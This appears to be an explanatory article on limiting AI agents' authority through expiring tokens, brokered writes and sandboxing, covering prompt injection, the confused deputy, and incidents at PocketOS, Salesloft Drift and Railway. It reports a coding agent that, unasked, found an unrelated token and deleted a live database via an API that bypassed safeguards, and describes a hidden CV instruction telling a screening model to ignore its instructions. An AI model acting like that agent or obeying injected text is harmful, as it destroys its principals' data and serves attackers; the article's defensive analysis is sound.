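# Limiting AI agent permissions: expiring authority, brokered writes and default sandboxing

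## Three ways to limit what an AI agent may do

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out through a tool, and the model reads the result and chooses again. People use agents to repair code, answer mail, run cloud servers and buy things, and each of these jobs requires permission to do something that matters. An agent may misuse that permission by mistake, or because it has read text that an attacker planted to steer it towards the attacker's goal.

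Engineers can limit the damage an AI agent can do in three broad ways, all meant to work even when the model behaves badly. They can let a permission expire once the agent has used it (non-persistent authority). They can withhold write access from the agent and have a separate program check its proposed changes and carry them out (policy-brokered write access). Or they can run the agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment that they open only where someone has decided to (containment by default). These names are descriptive, as the industry has no settled vocabulary for the patterns.

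### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a copy of the company's booking system that is used for testing changes and no longer starts. The model receives the request and a list of tools, and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the model in a loop, offers the tools and applies any rules the developer has set. The tools let the agent read files, run commands and use the hosting company's control interface. That last tool needs a credential, often called a token, a secret that a service accepts as proof that the caller may act.

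The model first makes a tool call, a single request to use a tool, to read the service's log. The harness fetches the log, which shows that the database is rejecting the service's password. The model requests the configuration file, finds an outdated password there, and makes another tool call to set a new one through the hosting company's interface. The harness attaches the token and sends the request. After a restart, the model reads the log again, finds no error and reports that the job is done.

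Nobody wrote that sequence beforehand. If the error in the log had been slightly different, the model might have deleted the database and built a new one as the quickest repair. If the token also covers the live booking system, one wrong identifier in the delete call erases the customers' records.

An agent's authority is the set of effects it can bring about with its credentials and access, and its blast radius is the most damage it could do with them. The repair needs only enough authority for one password change and one restart. The token in the example permits any action on the hosting account and will still work next month. This is standing authority, which stays available whether or not a task needs it. The deletion at the company PocketOS depended on a credential like this.

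### Requests that nobody wrote in advance

In computer security, access control determines who may do what to which resource. The simplest check looks up a user, an operation and an object in a table of rights. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that sixty years of such designs assume that trusted code fixes the set of possible requests, and that agents break this assumption. A payroll program issues the requests its programmers gave it, whereas an agent composes its own and revises them as it works.

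The change makes the field's best-known rule, the principle of least privilege, harder to apply. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) state that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The rule limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to inspect when someone has misused a privilege. An administrator can list the privileges the payroll program needs, but an agent's list depends on a plan that does not yet exist. Wei and Xiong describe a report that an agent could draft locally from approved records or produce by sending the same records to an outside analysis service. An administrator who grants exactly what the second plan needs has followed least privilege but has still allowed a disclosure that the job did not require.

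The details of a user's request also get lost before permissions are checked. For example, a user wants a particular summary sent to Alice. The agent's credential permits it to send mail, and the mail server confirms that the credential is valid. Every check passes, but none covers the recipient or the content. Wei and Xiong would therefore express authority as effects, such as data disclosed or money spent, instead of as a list of tools.

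Employees also decide what to do as they go along, and companies still give them passwords. This suggests that an agent choosing its own requests is only half of the difficulty. The other half is how easily text from a stranger can determine those requests.

Prompt injection is the placing of text in what an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. In the repair example, the attacker would only have to get a line into the log, perhaps by making a booking under a name that contains a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

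Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so that the engine never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. The developer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one stretch of text, from which it predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word). David C concludes that nobody may ever fully cure prompt injection the way parameterised queries cured SQL injection.

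Developers can partly defend against these attacks by training models to rank the user's instructions above anything in a document, marking untrusted passages, or scanning for attacks. The first two can make an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases is weaker because an attacker can reword the same command endlessly. David C advises developers to plan for a successful attack, which at worst would give the attacker the agent's tools, and to constrain those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that contains no language model.

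The article also cites a rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it processes. In the repair, the agent would lose the hosting token as soon as it read a log that strangers can write to. This would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the repair unless another component could make the change for the agent.

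### The confused deputy and ambient authority

David C describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by the systems designer Norm Hardy. The article recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

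Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could save statistics on how customers used the programming language. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

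In Hardy's account, the obvious repairs fail. Making the compiler refuse the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and making it refuse the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to send output there. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence. The staff then added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen logical operators.

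He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its licence, and could not keep them apart. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the condition that makes this possible ambient authority. This is authority that a program exercises without selecting it; in practice, a program has it by running under someone's account. When a program on a Unix system asks to open a file, it presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone judged worthy.

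A coding agent that a developer starts from a terminal can inherit the developer's access. *Zero Ambient Authority*, an article by grith, a company that sells security software for agents, lists what this includes: keys for logging in to other machines, cloud tokens, browser cookies, and every file and network address the developer can reach. The operating system would not stop the agent from following an injected instruction to read a login key, because the developer is allowed to read that key.

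Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. The idea dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described computations that each run with a list of capabilities. Each entry in the list points to an object and states the permitted actions.

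Capabilities help less with agents than they did with compilers. Hardy's compiler had a definite purpose for each file and lacked only a way to express it. Injected text changes the model's goal, so an agent with a legitimate capability to send mail can still send the wrong mail. It is still useful to control which permissions the agent holds, how long it holds them, and what stands between its actions and their effects.

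### What each pattern bounds

Non-persistent authority limits how long an agent holds its permissions. The agent receives a credential for one task or one call, and the credential expires when that task or call ends. Corporate security teams use the term "zero standing privilege" when no account keeps powerful rights between jobs, and "just-in-time access" when rights are granted at the start of a job. The repair agent might get a token that can restart the test service for fifteen minutes, so a thief who found the token in a log file the next day could not use it.

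Older capability systems achieved something close to this with an intermediary. Miller and colleagues describe a version, dating back to 1974, in which a program called Alice lends a program called Bob the use of a third, Carol. Alice gives Bob a forwarder that passes Bob's messages on to Carol. Alice or a timer can switch the forwarder off, which ends access for Bob and for any program Bob has shared it with.

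Expiry does not limit what an agent does while its credential still works. Deleting a database takes one call, so an agent could do it with a credential that lasts only fifteen minutes. Expiry can also interrupt a task. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem that arises when an owner withdraws access to a file that someone is using. Letting the user finish may expose the data, but cutting the user off may ruin the work. The same choice arises if a credential expires while an agent is halfway through moving a database. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since such a system can keep allowing access after the permission has ended.

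Policy-brokered write access limits which changes take effect. The agent proposes a change, and a separate component, the policy broker, checks the proposal against its rules and permits, alters, delays or refuses it. Only the broker holds the write credential. This approach is also commonly called staged writes, because the proposal waits in a holding area before it can change a real system. For the repair, the broker would hold the hosting token, accept a new password for a test service, and pass any deletion request to a person.

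Saltzer and Schroeder described an earlier form of this arrangement, which they called a protected subsystem. It is a bundle of programs and data. Outside programs cannot access the data directly and can only call the bundle at fixed entry points, so the owner can program any rule for using the data. Their examples include a file that is open only on weekdays between nine and four, and a file that changes only if two users agree.

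A broker can block only the harmful writes that its rules can detect. A patch that repairs the test service but also opens a security hole may satisfy every rule about format, size and destination. Sending more proposals to a person helps up to a point, but someone who has approved forty harmless requests in a morning will probably not read the next one carefully. Brokering writes also does not by itself limit what an agent can read, so an agent may put a secret in a proposal that looks routine, and the broker may then publish it.

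Containment by default limits what an agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose files and network stay closed unless someone opens them. Saltzer and Schroeder called the general principle fail-safe defaults and defended it on practical grounds. When a system grants access item by item, a mistake usually locks out someone who needs to get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden items usually lets someone in, and nobody may notice. For the repair, the sandbox would contain a copy of the service's files and allow outbound traffic (egress) only to the hosting company. It would not contain the developer's login keys, so the agent could not read them.

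The hard part is controlling what gets out through the permitted openings. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson judged this rule quite impractical. He then listed the ways data could leak. The program can write to a file that its owner may read, send the owner a message, or encode data in the bill for its services. It can also speed up and slow down, so that another program on the same machine reads the signal from the machine's performance. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the changes in performance a covert channel, meaning one not intended for communication.

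For agents, the legitimate channels seem the more pressing worry, because an agent needs wide ones to do useful work. It writes code that others will download and sends requests to services that store what they receive. The grith article similarly argues that a sandbox cannot distinguish a proper file read from the first step of a theft when both fall within its scope. Lampson added that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong output as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

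A sandbox also does not limit what an agent can do to the outside systems it is allowed to reach. If the hosting token is inside the sandbox and the agent can connect to the hosting company, the sandbox will not block a call that deletes the live database.

### What the enforcing component must be like

Each pattern needs a component that can refuse the agent. In the 1970s, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, had already described a mechanism for doing this, called a reference monitor. The monitor stands between programs and resources and compares each attempted access with a list of what the user may do.

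Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamperproof, since otherwise an attacker can change its answers. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough that people can analyze and test it and know that the analysis and tests are complete. Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have violated the third requirement, because the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

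Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to run any program, whereas earlier defences had aimed at outsiders. An agent that has a command line and has just read an injected instruction fits that description surprisingly well.

By these standards a language model cannot be its own monitor, because text can alter its behaviour and nobody can test a large model completely. A prompt that forbids deletions may well make them rarer, but no mechanism checks each call against it. The harness is ordinary code and could in principle qualify. However, it is not tamperproof if the agent can edit the harness's settings file, and it is not always invoked if the agent can open a command line and reach the same service with a token it found on the disk.

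*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) shows how these limits can be combined in a small system, PunkGo, which records and controls what agents do on a personal computer. PunkGo treats the model as untrusted and its own core as the only trusted part. It rejects any action not covered by a prior declaration. It issues temporary grants, which an agent may pass to another agent only with equal or narrower rights, and it can hold selected actions until a person approves them. Zhang measured a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds per action, so checking every action need not slow an agent noticeably. In Zhang's own adversarial tests, PunkGo's guarantees held against agents without special privileges. However, anyone with full administrator rights on the machine, including an agent that obtained them, can stop PunkGo and rewrite its records.

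## Two failures of standing credentials: PocketOS and Salesloft Drift

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses, had no such component between a coding agent and its live database. In April 2026, the agent deleted the database with a single request. Eight months earlier, an intruder had stolen the tokens of a sales chatbot called Drift and used them to copy customer records from companies that had installed it. Both losses depended on standing authority, but the agent did its damage in seconds, while the intruder took days.

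### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted the day after it happened. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, an agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran in Cursor, a popular AI code editor, and used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. It ran into a credential mismatch (roughly, login details that did not agree).

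The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, keeps a customer's data. Nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the hosting account, with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

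The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway said in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane thought this was hard to find. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

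Crane wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives thirty hours as the length of the outage, but by then Crane had restored the old backup and the rental companies were working again, with large gaps in their records. Railway recovered the database soon afterwards, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer got all of its data back. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggests, because Railway had copies that PocketOS did not know about.

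Those copies explain part of the disagreement between the two accounts. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case a data centre fails. The deletion removed the customer's own backups from view, so they looked lost. Crane's complaint still holds, because a customer planning a recovery cannot rely on a backup that only the hosting company can see and will not promise to restore.

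### A token for web addresses

Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom web addresses for PocketOS's services through the command line. It also authorised every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting live volumes. Crane writes that Railway did not warn of this on its page for creating tokens, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if the company had known.

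PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more limited token. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it carries an administrator's full powers, and says that customers cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offered four kinds of access. An account token gives access to everything its owner can reach, a workspace token to one team's projects, and a project token to as little as one environment. The fourth kind uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an outside application limited permissions. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

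Abdelwahab is right that Railway's tokens can differ in where they work, but Crane seems to be right that, OAuth aside, they do not differ in what they allow. Railway's *Public API* documentation, as of December 2026, lists no token that can only change web addresses. To manage the live service's addresses with a project token, PocketOS would have needed one for the production environment, and the documentation mentions no restriction on deleting volumes there. The narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects but might well have left this database exposed.

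Railway checks some tokens for permission to delete, but not tokens like this one. In a 2026 thread on Railway's support forum, *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, the customer brezzy1337 asked why a token could create services but not delete them, and also asked for tokens limited to reading or creating. A Railway employee replied that the token must have been an OAuth token, because Railway checks those for permission to delete, and that personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely".

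Ten minutes after the deletion, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, who replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." (Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves.) However, Railway's API documentation described the command as permanent, and another customer had already lost a live database to it on 13 April. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on the support forum, that customer explains that two volumes were in conflict and the wrong one was deleted in an attempt to fix the problem. In a parallel thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee answered that the API deletes immediately and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the website's dashboard.

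The earlier case weakens Abdelwahab's argument that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the API treats them alike, whereas an agent often does not. The customer of 13 April mentions no agent and describes the deletion in the first person. People hurrying to fix a broken database also make this mistake, though agents probably make it more often, if only because they send more requests.

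### The agent's "confession"

Crane then asked the agent to explain the deletion, and its reply listed the rules it had broken. According to the reply, the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked the volume's identifier or read Railway's documentation. Crane treats the reply as a confession and mentions it in the post's title.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model explains its actions by generating likely text from the conversation so far, and it has no stored record of its earlier computation. The conversation now contained the rules, the command, its result and a demand for an explanation, so an apology that matched each rule to a violation was likely regardless of what had produced the command. Any text the agent wrote just before sending the request would be somewhat better evidence, but Crane's post does not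 include it.

The confession is more useful as evidence about the rules. It quotes an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted a disk through a hosting company's API, so the instruction's wording did not cover the deletion, although its purpose plainly did. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions.

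Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet this condition, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can also type its name. Approval by text message would work, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

### What Railway changed

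Railway already had several safeguards. Its dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours and listed changes for the user to review before they took effect. Railway's built-in agent left destructive operations for the user to approve. The agent at PocketOS bypassed all of these by calling the API directly. The safeguards therefore failed the requirement in Anderson's 1972 report that the system must always invoke the check. Abdelwahab calls the route a "legacy endpoint", although Railway's documentation still presents the API as the one that powers the dashboard.

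Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the API. The system now marks the volume as deleted but keeps the data during that window, so the customer can undo the deletion. Railway (2026) wrote in its 1 May changelog that a runaway script or agent could no longer wipe out data with one request. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups.

Soft deletion is a robust fix because it does not depend on judging whether a request is sensible, but somebody has to notice the deletion before the recovery window closes. At PocketOS the two-day window would have run from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon, and Crane noticed almost at once because the live service had lost its data. If an agent deleted a volume that people open once a month, the window could easily close before anyone looked.

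Railway has been slower to change its tokens. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose between them, but in December 2026 an account token still allowed any action its owner could take. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. In November, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that administrators could now see and revoke every workspace token, which previously only the token's creator could do. This makes forgotten workspace tokens easier to find, but the token at PocketOS was an account token.

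Railway recommends that agents instead connect through its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use. The agent's software then receives short-lived tokens, which removes the hazard of a powerful, permanent token sitting in a file on the developer's disk. Railway had been promoting this server the day before the deletion, and Crane warned readers against connecting it to live systems. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

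### Drift's stolen tokens

Drift was a chatbot owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to visitors and connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. Each business authorised the connection through OAuth, and Salesforce issued Drift a token giving access to that business's data. Salesloft held the tokens for all its customers, so an intruder who obtained them could act as Drift at hundreds of companies.

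According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025 and downloaded the contents of several repositories. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud environment and took the tokens. In September 2025 CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered either system or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

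Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat-intelligence staff, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder exported large volumes of data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August. The intruder then searched the exports for passwords and for keys to other services, and Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting such credentials was the main aim. Drift's language model played no part in the theft, because the intruder had already taken the chatbot's tokens and did not need to trick it.

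Google's team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, The Hacker News reported that only 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact. The number of organisations that lost data probably lies between these figures.

One victim, Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The company runs network and security services for websites and had used Drift to let visitors contact it. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce data at 22:14 on 12 August and listed the kinds of record stored there. Over the next two days, the intruder studied how Cloudflare handled support cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, the intruder returned on 16 August to count the cases. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of all of them in just over three minutes, then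 deleted the export job to hide the theft.

No token expired in time to stop the intruder. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce, including the refresh tokens that an application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. The intruder had also taken tokens for an email feature of Drift and used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens only after discovering the theft on 28 August. Salesloft later replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

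Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, six days after the export. It searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. Revoking the Drift token by then could not have protected these tokens, because the intruder already had copies.

### Stolen and misused authority

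At Cloudflare the intruder spent four and a half days preparing, so a shorter-lived token might have expired before the export began. Since the breach, Cloudflare has replaced the secrets for its connected services every week. If it had done so earlier, and the replacement day had fallen at random, the token would have stopped working before the export in about two cases out of three. This estimate is generous, because an intruder facing a deadline could have skipped the preparation and run the three-minute export at once. The replacement token would also have gone to Drift, and the intruder may still have been able to reach the place where Salesloft kept it; a short lifetime protects much less when an intruder can also obtain new tokens.

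Limits on where a token worked could also have helped. The stolen email tokens opened only the accounts that users had connected to Drift, not others in the same company. The Salesforce tokens had no comparable limit on location. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known list of network addresses, while the intruder connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If Salesforce had refused Drift's tokens from addresses not on that list, the intruder could not have used them this way. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions.

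The deletion at PocketOS took less time than almost any token lifetime, so a shorter lifetime could have helped only if the token had expired before the agent went looking for one. If it had expired when the work on web addresses was done, the token the agent found in the file would not have worked. Expiry would not help when a developer gives an agent a fresh token for a job and the agent misunderstands the job.

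In that situation other limits matter more. Railway would probably have refused the deletion if the only token within reach had been a project token for staging. A program that checked each change could have held the deletion for a person to approve, and the 48-hour window would have let Crane reverse it immediately. Reversal would not have helped Drift customers such as Cloudflare, which still had its support cases after the theft but could not take back the intruder's copies.

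Railway itself suffered a theft in October 2026 that involved both kinds of weakness. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incident Report* how an attacker partly escaped the isolation around a customer's build, the process that turns source code into a running program, and took a credential from the build server. Railway had intended the credential only for finishing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it and let the attacker read secrets from other builds. Railway revoked the credential about ten hours after the escape, but by then the attacker had used it to copy Railway's own source code. The attacker ran AI agents over the copy to find further ways in.

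Railway's engineers expelled the attacker the next morning and later cancelled every user session and token. By then, the attacker had decrypted secrets from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces. Cooper and colleagues believe the targets were customers' keys for AI services, and eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) reports the charges run up with the stolen keys. Railway could not revoke those keys because other companies had issued them.

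## Expiring tokens in OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Web services commonly use OAuth to issue tokens that carry limited permissions and expire automatically. Drift's customers used it to connect the chatbot to Salesforce, and MCP has used it since March 2025. OAuth separates a user's permission from the tokens that carry it, so a service can replace or cancel a token without ending the permission. Short-lived tokens limit an agent only if its software cannot renew them indefinitely, and many live MCP servers do not require a token.

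### From consent to token

Suppose Maria, a bookkeeper, asks an agent to summarise last month's invoices, which her company keeps in an online document store. The agent reaches the store through an MCP server, a program that offers the store's functions as tools. The MCP client is the part of the harness that connects to this server. An authorization server, run by the store or by another company, signs Maria in and issues the tokens.

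The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), sets out how the client gets its first token:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the error code 401 and tells the client how to find the authorization server. It can also name the scope the request needs, such as `files:read`. A scope is a label for a set of permitted operations.
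2. The client opens Maria's browser at the authorization server's sign-in page. The link names the scope and the MCP server, and includes a scrambled copy of a random secret that the client has just made.
3. Maria signs in and consents. The authorization server sends a one-time code back to the client through the browser.
4. The client presents the code together with the original secret. The authorization server checks the secret against the scrambled copy and issues an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
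5. The client attaches the access token to every later request.

Maria's password never reaches the agent. A method called PKCE uses the random secret to protect the one-time code. A program that intercepts the code cannot exchange it without the secret.

Each access token also has an audience, the service that may accept it. An MCP server must reject any token that the authorization server issued for a different service, and it must not pass Maria's token on. To call another company's interface, it must obtain a separate token. The attacker in the October theft at Railway exploited a missing audience check.

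When the access token expires, the MCP server returns a 401 again. The client can send Maria back to the consent page or, if it has a refresh token, use that to get a new access token from the authorization server without involving her. Having two tokens helps security because the access token travels with every request and may end up in a server's logs, while the refresh token goes only to the authorization server.

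Revocation cancels a token or a whole grant early, for instance because Maria has left the company, but it may not take effect at once. Many access tokens are signed statements that a service can verify without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but a service that relies on this check alone will keep accepting a cancelled token until the expiry time written inside it. A one-hour lifetime therefore limits the delay to one hour, provided the authorization server also stops accepting the refresh token.

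### What MCP requires

MCP's rules are stricter about where a token works than about how long it lasts. The table combines rules from the main specification and its companion document, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Practice | Status in the July 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional |
| Checking that a token's audience is this server | Required |
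| Passing the client's token on to another service | Forbidden |
| Using PKCE | Required of clients |
| Requesting only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended |
| Keeping earlier scopes when requesting a new one | Recommended |
| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Recommended, with no figure given |
| Replacing a refresh token each time a client uses it | Required for clients that cannot keep a secret |

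Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that offers its tools to anyone who connects still complies with the specification. The OAuth rules also do not cover MCP servers that run on the user's computer and exchange text directly with the client. These servers should take their credentials from their environment, which in practice usually means settings or files that the developer's account can read. Whether such a credential expires depends on what the developer put there.

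An agent's scope can grow during a session. Suppose Maria reads the summary and asks the agent to correct an invoice. The MCP server refuses the change with a 403 error that lists the missing scope, `files:write`. The client should then request a token that covers this scope and every scope it requested before. The server may list only the scopes the current operation needs, so a client that requested only those could lose the ability to read. The procedure has no step for giving up `files:write` once the invoice is correct, so every later token can change files, even though each may last only an hour.

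*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the foundation that oversees MCP, attributes these choices to how long agents work. An agent may work across several systems, need more privileges as it learns more, and continue long after the user has left. Refresh tokens and added scopes let it do all this without interruption. As a result, MCP gives developers more help with extending an agent's authority than with ending it.

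### Narrowing a grant for one task

Maria's access token may cover every invoice in the store even when a task concerns only one. Token exchange addresses this by letting a program present the token it holds and receive another with less authority. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a version for the services inside one organisation.

Suppose the agent asks the company's payment system to pay invoice 311, for €400. The request arrives at the system's public entry point with an access token. The entry point sends this token to a transaction token service, along with the requested scope and the payment details. The service checks the access token and returns a signed transaction token that records the user, the invoice and the amount. The entry point passes the transaction token to the program that schedules payments, which passes it unchanged to the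 program that contacts the bank. If an intruder has taken over the scheduling program and requests €4,000, the program that contacts the bank can compare this with the signed amount and refuse.

A transaction token lasts for minutes or less and has no refresh token. It must never contain the original access token, which a thief could extract and use elsewhere. Its scope must be no wider than that of the token presented, and the service must refuse the exchange if it cannot determine the original scope.

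The limit on scope is an example of attenuation, the rule that a delegate can receive no more authority than the delegator has. If Maria holds permissions A₀ and grants A₁ to the agent, which grants A₂ to a helper agent, then A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀. Wei and Xiong prove, under stated assumptions, that this relation holds along a whole chain of delegations in their model of access control.

If the same rule applied to time, each token would expire no later than the one it came from. The transaction token draft instead allows a service to issue a token that outlives the one presented, and later to replace it with another that lasts longer still. It recommends but does not require a limit on the number of replacements. The extra time is small when tokens last a few minutes, but a series of replacements could extend a task's authority well past the expiry of Maria's own token.

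Attenuation also limits each delegate separately, so together they can do more than the user intended. In Wei and Xiong's example, two agents that each have permission for one purchase will buy two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record of the budget, and each must reserve an amount from it before buying.

### Binding a token to its holder

A thief who copies a transaction token can use it until it expires. A service can reject reused tokens by recording each transaction's identifier, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues note that this is not always feasible when several copies of a service run without shared memory.

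Ordinary access tokens have the same weakness, and it lasts longer. Most, including those MCP clients send, are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *Back to the Future*, an article by identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, recommends binding tokens to their holders, for example with a protocol called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). The client creates two linked keys, keeps one private and gives the public one to the authorization server, which ties the token to it. For each request, the client signs a short statement with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. A thief who finds only the token in a log cannot produce the signature.

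Binding a token to a private key does not stop an intruder who controls the machine that holds both, because the intruder can sign requests too. It also does not help against prompt injection, because the harness signs a misled agent's requests like any others.

### Work at the IETF and NIST

Transaction tokens are fairly close to becoming a standard. The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has reached consensus on a draft and aims to submit it for approval in December 2026. The draft covers software services in general. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a version for agents, but no working group has adopted it.

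In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how developers can apply or extend OAuth and existing methods for identifying software. They aim to identify the gaps but define no new protocols. An IETF working group on software identity has adopted this draft and replaced it with one of its own.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In its February paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked the industry basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for only one task and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, but on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity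 and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), it still invites views on what the project should cover.

MCP's specification leaves out agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation and audit, according to *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, an article by the security vendor Tigera. For now, developers have to handle these themselves.

### How much a shorter lifetime helps

If a token is equally likely to be stolen at any moment in its lifetime, the thief has half that lifetime left to use it on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, which is 1/2,160 as long.

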